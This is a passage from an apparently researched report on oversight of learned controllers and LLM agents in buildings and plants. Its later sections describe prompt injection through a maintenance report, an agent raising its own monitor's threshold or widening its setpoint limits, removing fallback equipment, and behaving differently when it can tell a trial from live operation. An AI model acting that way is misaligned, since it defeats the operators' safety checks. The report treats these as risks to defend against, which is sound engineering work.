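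Overrides give an early sign that a controller is losing its operators' support, if someone records the reasons for them. An operator who switches the controller off every hot afternoon may have noticed a fault or may distrust an unfamiliar action, and the two need different remedies.

A slower problem is that people can lose practice. There is little direct evidence of this with learned controllers, because most trials have lasted only weeks or months. The concern is clearest where people are the fallback. Before the learned controller at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the column's valves about 96 times a day. With the controller in routine use, they may need to adjust them only when something has gone wrong, which is when the task is hardest, and new staff may never have done it.

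Restoring power after the Iberian blackout also depended on procedures that people rarely use. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine lists technical causes, including generators that were difficult to start and voice systems that stopped working, so lack of practice doesn't fully explain the failures. The panel still recommends realistic restart tests every three years and joint training at least that often.

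Plants can practise using their fallbacks much more cheaply than national grids can. The BCOOLER trials changed controllers daily, which also exercised the existing rules and the handover. After such a trial, a plant could return to its existing controller for one day in 30. If the learned controller saves 9%, this would reduce the average saving to 8.7%. Where operators are the fallback, they could run the equipment by hand that day, with the learned controller in shadow mode.

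## What carries over to AI agents that run physical systems

The learned controllers described so far can send only a fixed set of commands, such as BCOOLER's 12 setpoints and on-off commands. An AI agent built on a large language model (LLM) chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools, such as a database search, a simulator or a link to a plant's control system. Its tools and passwords determine what it can do to the plant, so engineers have to check which of the earlier safeguards still work.

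### Diagnosis at two gas plants

The best-documented industrial use of AI agents is diagnosis. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant in use at two gas-fired power stations. When a turbine trips, an engineer has to trace the shutdown signal backwards through the control logic, which can take hours. The assistant traces the signal on a map of the logic, which has 221,000 nodes at one site, and explains the result. It can read alarms and past measurements but can't write to the control system.

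Fu and Gabriel, who work for the control system's maker, GE Vernova, gave the language model less to do with each redesign. In the first version, a model read the logic from 6,979 pages of printouts, and only about half of the connections it found were correct. The team then learned that the control software could export the same information directly.

A later version let an LLM agent plan its own searches. In the version now in use, each request triggers one of eight fixed searches, ordinary software runs the search, and the LLM explains the results. On 40 test questions, the fixed searches scored 94% and the agent 85%. The agent took more than 108 seconds on its slowest 5% of questions, compared with about 13 seconds for the fixed searches, and it sometimes answered without searching.

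The size of this difference is uncertain, because all the questions concerned the logic around one alarm and another language model graded the answers. Fu and Gabriel also did not measure whether the assistant speeds up operators or shortens outages. But the test suggests that restricting an agent to a short menu does not have to make it less useful, as long as engineers can list the tasks in advance.

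### Advice and setpoints in buildings

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. Only four were pilots, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies of control, 12 used only simulation. One study of a hospital's chillers was presented as a field study but tested its controller in a simulation calibrated to the plant.

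The main live trial, reported in *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), took place in a 322 m² office in Yokohama with seven air-conditioning units and about 19 people. A language model suggested temperature setpoints based on sensor readings, past data and the occupants' comfort ratings. The paper reports up to 47.9% less energy use and up to 26.4% better comfort than under the baseline. According to Neubauer and colleagues, the trial covered about seven and a half weeks in two periods.

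Neubauer and colleagues call this closed-loop control, but Sawada and colleagues describe a system that sent its setpoints to the occupants, who could change the thermostats. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving occupants advice than for unsupervised control. The language model's contribution is also unclear, since a simple rule with the same occupancy data and comfort ratings might have achieved much of the energy saving.

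*ThermoLLM* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that LLM control of heating and cooling is "already highly feasible". Neubauer and colleagues consider it ready only for further supervised trials, which is the more reasonable conclusion from a trial in one office.

An early test by Sawada and colleagues shows why the commands need checking. They asked GPT-4 to cool four rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C towards a target of 22 °C. Its commands gave the 19 °C room more cooling than the 23 °C room, and only about 30% of its attempts ranked the rooms consistently. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o were the most common models in the 66 studies. Today's models are far more capable, so these errors are weak evidence of how often a current model would make them. Live trials of current models would be needed to measure that.

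A language model can also work one level higher, adjusting the tuning of an MPC controller on a slow timescale while its solver still enforces the temperature and equipment limits. Neubauer and colleagues consider this suitable for supervised trials if the language model can't override the solver and a fixed fallback is available.

### Agents that send commands or change control logic

In some research systems, agents issue commands themselves. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents receive descriptions of events in an automated system and send commands to its modules. In *LC-Opt* (2025), Naug, Guillen and colleagues designed a group of agents to cool the Frontier supercomputer, working with a digital twin of its cooling system. One agent chooses the cooling commands, using a language model trained to copy a reinforcement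 learning policy. Another manages control parameters and the other agents' settings.

Language models can also write control logic. Sawada and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced control code with correct syntax. *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists a later system, Spec2Control, which its developers evaluated on several plants. These tools help engineers write logic, which is different from letting an agent rewrite the logic of a running plant.

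Control logic can be syntactically correct and still be wrong. Neubauer and colleagues similarly warn that LLM-written models of buildings can run without errors but contain the wrong floor areas or equipment schedules. An engineer can catch such a mistake before anyone uses the model, but a mistake in live control logic takes effect immediately.

Suppliers increasingly build AI into control equipment, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Their announcements show which products exist, but it takes measured trials to judge how well they work. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), which compares LLM agents with PID control, calls the use of LLMs in real-time plant operation "underexplored".

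### Limits on numbers and limits on access

If an agent can only propose setpoints, the simplest shield, which clips each setpoint to a fixed range, carries over unchanged. For example, a local controller that limits chilled water setpoints to between 6.5 and 7.5 °C would reduce a request for 12 °C to 7.5 °C, whether the request came from a neural network, a language model that made an error or an attacker.

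Attackers are a greater concern here than with earlier controllers, because a language model reads text as well as measurements. Someone could hide an instruction in a maintenance report, and the agent might follow it. Both CISA and Neubauer et al. list this risk, known as prompt injection. The clipping doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits the effect on the setpoint.

The shield gives no protection if the agent can edit the controller's configuration. The agent could widen the permitted range to 5–12 °C, perhaps because someone had asked it to save more energy, and the shield would then accept a command of 12 °C. Engineers therefore have to keep the limits where the agent has no permission to write.

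An agent that logs in with an engineer's account can do everything that engineer can, regardless of its written instructions. It should have its own account with only the permissions its task requires. CISA also recommends recording the AI system's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from the actions of a person or another machine.

An agent can also act through people. In another early test by Sawada and colleagues, GPT-4 advised an occupant to move to a warmer room. That advice was harmless, but an agent in a process plant might tell a technician to open a bypass valve, and limits on setpoints would not block that instruction. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that such assistants explain established procedures rather than invent new maintenance actions. A technician should also be able to see which procedure an instruction comes from.

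### When the agent can reach its own monitor

The Simplex architecture assumes that a faulty controller can do harm only through the commands it sends. An agent with wider access can break this assumption without intending to escape control.

Suppose the operators of the server hall ask an agent to reduce unnecessary switching, and it raises the monitor's threshold from 23.5 to 25.5 °C. As with the sensor that read 2 °C too low, the hall could then reach 29 °C, 2 °C over its limit. The agent did what the operators asked, and the monitor and fallback worked as configured. The mistake was letting the agent change a number that the safety calculation depends on.

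Even if the monitor's settings are protected, an agent could undermine the fallback by taking away something it needs. For example, an agent that plans maintenance might take the standby chiller out of service on a hot day. Each step could be within the agent's permissions, yet the fallback would no longer have enough cooling. Engineers should trace everything the fallback depends on, including power, network connections and spare equipment, and check which parts the agent can affect. They can then try forbidden changes from the agent's account and confirm that the system blocks them.

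A second language model is a weak substitute for this separation. Naug and colleagues include an agent that monitors the others' performance, which may help find faults. But if it uses the same kind of model and receives the same misleading text as the agents it monitors, it may make the same mistake they do, a form of shared-cause failure. The monitor that protects the equipment should use its own measurements and a simple rule that doesn't depend on a language model.

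*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a similar division. Language models can help draft specifications and plans, but they don't control the equipment directly, and independent tools check their output wherever engineers can define what is correct. If a language model drafts a safety limit from a manual, someone should check the limit against the equipment, not just ask the model whether it is right.

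### Tests and records after a model changes

Most of the stages for handing over authority also apply to LLM agents, but the tests need to be repeated more times. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. If an agent gives an unsafe command in 2% of identical trials, a single trial will miss it 98% of the time. For each situation they want to cover, engineers would need about 149 independent trials without an unsafe command to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%.

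Silent running also assumes that the controller would behave the same way if its commands took effect. A fixed neural network that receives only measurements cannot distinguish a silent trial from live operation, but an agent that reads its own instructions, logs or tool descriptions may be able to, and it might behave differently in the trial. The trial should therefore use the same instructions and tools as live operation, with separate software blocking the commands.

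A record without failures is evidence only about the version that produced it. Neubauer and colleagues warn that companies may update hosted models without telling users. If a new model arrives every 90 days and earlier results are excluded, 90 days without a failure supports an upper bound of only about 3.3% on the daily chance of failure, or about one failure a month. Years of such operation don't lower the bound for the current model. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or stored memory can also make earlier results inapplicable.

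GE Vernova's assistant avoids part of this problem because its model runs on a server at the plant and the owner can decide when to replace it. Its developers also rebuild the map of the control logic whenever the plant's configuration changes. For an agent with more authority, engineers could replay recorded events through each new version, then run it silently before giving it control. The old record can help them choose those events, but it doesn't establish that the new version is safe.

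### What cybersecurity agencies recommend

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote its December 2025 guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they do use AI, it advises them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and make sure that conventional automation or manual operation can take over.

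The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving outside software a permanent way in. GE Vernova's assistant fits this advice because it runs on site and only reads data. A cloud agent that writes setpoints every five minutes fits it less well. Google's 2018 data-centre controller also sent commands from the cloud, so the concern isn't specific to language models. A local program that accepts only a few numerical commands and checks each one would reduce the risk, but the connection would remain.

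Some equipment, such as solar inverters, acts too fast for people to approve each command. It needs automatic limits instead, and people can approve those limits and any changes to them.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on high-risk systems. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. After a change to the law in July 2026, duties for the listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules begin on 2 August 2028.

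The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the component's intended purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for performance optimisation or automation don't qualify on that basis. But the law firm Orrick notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

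An agent that adjusts a heating network's setpoints to save energy might therefore fall outside the high-risk category if separate controls prevented any dangerous result. If the agent could also change those controls, its developer would have a much weaker argument for excluding it from the category. A neural network that decides when to cut off an unsafe gas supply would probably be high-risk. The law gives developers a practical reason to keep optimisation and protection separate.

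Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to meet the high-risk duties only after a substantial modification. For LLM agents, whether the duties apply may depend largely on whether a new underlying model or a new permission counts as such a modification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

### The arguments for wider authority

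One argument for using AI agents is that fixed rules don't improve by themselves. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) describes a deployed controller as "a fixed artifact in a world that keeps changing". A language model could use new logs, manuals and research without someone rewriting the controller. This is an advantage, but the agent doesn't need to change a running plant to provide it. It could propose a better rule and test it in simulation, and engineers could then install it. The Berkeley engineers who turned lessons from MPC into simple schedules improved their existing controller in much the same way.

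Faster response is a stronger reason for giving agents wider authority, because a delay can turn a small fault into a shutdown. Unusual faults are also hard to cover with rules written in advance. *From Detection to Action* (2026), from an Imperial College London laboratory supported by the equipment maker ABB, proposes LLM agents that help process plants recover from faults. The agents check their actions before carrying them out.

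But a fault may also make the sensors and the plant model unreliable, so the checks can fail when they matter most. The agent's speed matters too, because a 109-second delay like those in GE Vernova's test would allow about 0.9 °C of warming in the server hall. A read-only assistant can still provide some of the benefit by finding the likely cause of the fault while operators and existing controls deal with the plant.

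Neubauer and colleagues report that the expertise to run advanced building controls is scarce and hard to retain. They see this as a reason to use LLMs for engineering work and operator support, while advocates of autonomy could use it to argue for agents that need less supervision. But a site with too few skilled staff to run its equipment may also have too few to take over when the agent fails. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, which would worsen the shortage. Giving an agent more authority is therefore easier to justify where an automatic fallback can run the site without expert help.

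CISA and Neubauer and colleagues oppose unsupervised LLM control of safety-critical equipment because nobody has shown that it is reliable enough. Neubauer and colleagues add that this reflects current evidence rather than a permanent limit. A useful next trial would give an agent control of a few setpoints in a building for a full year, with a fixed model version and limits the agent cannot change. Alternating between the agent and well-tuned rules would show whether the agent saves energy, and regular fallback tests would show whether the building can still run without it.
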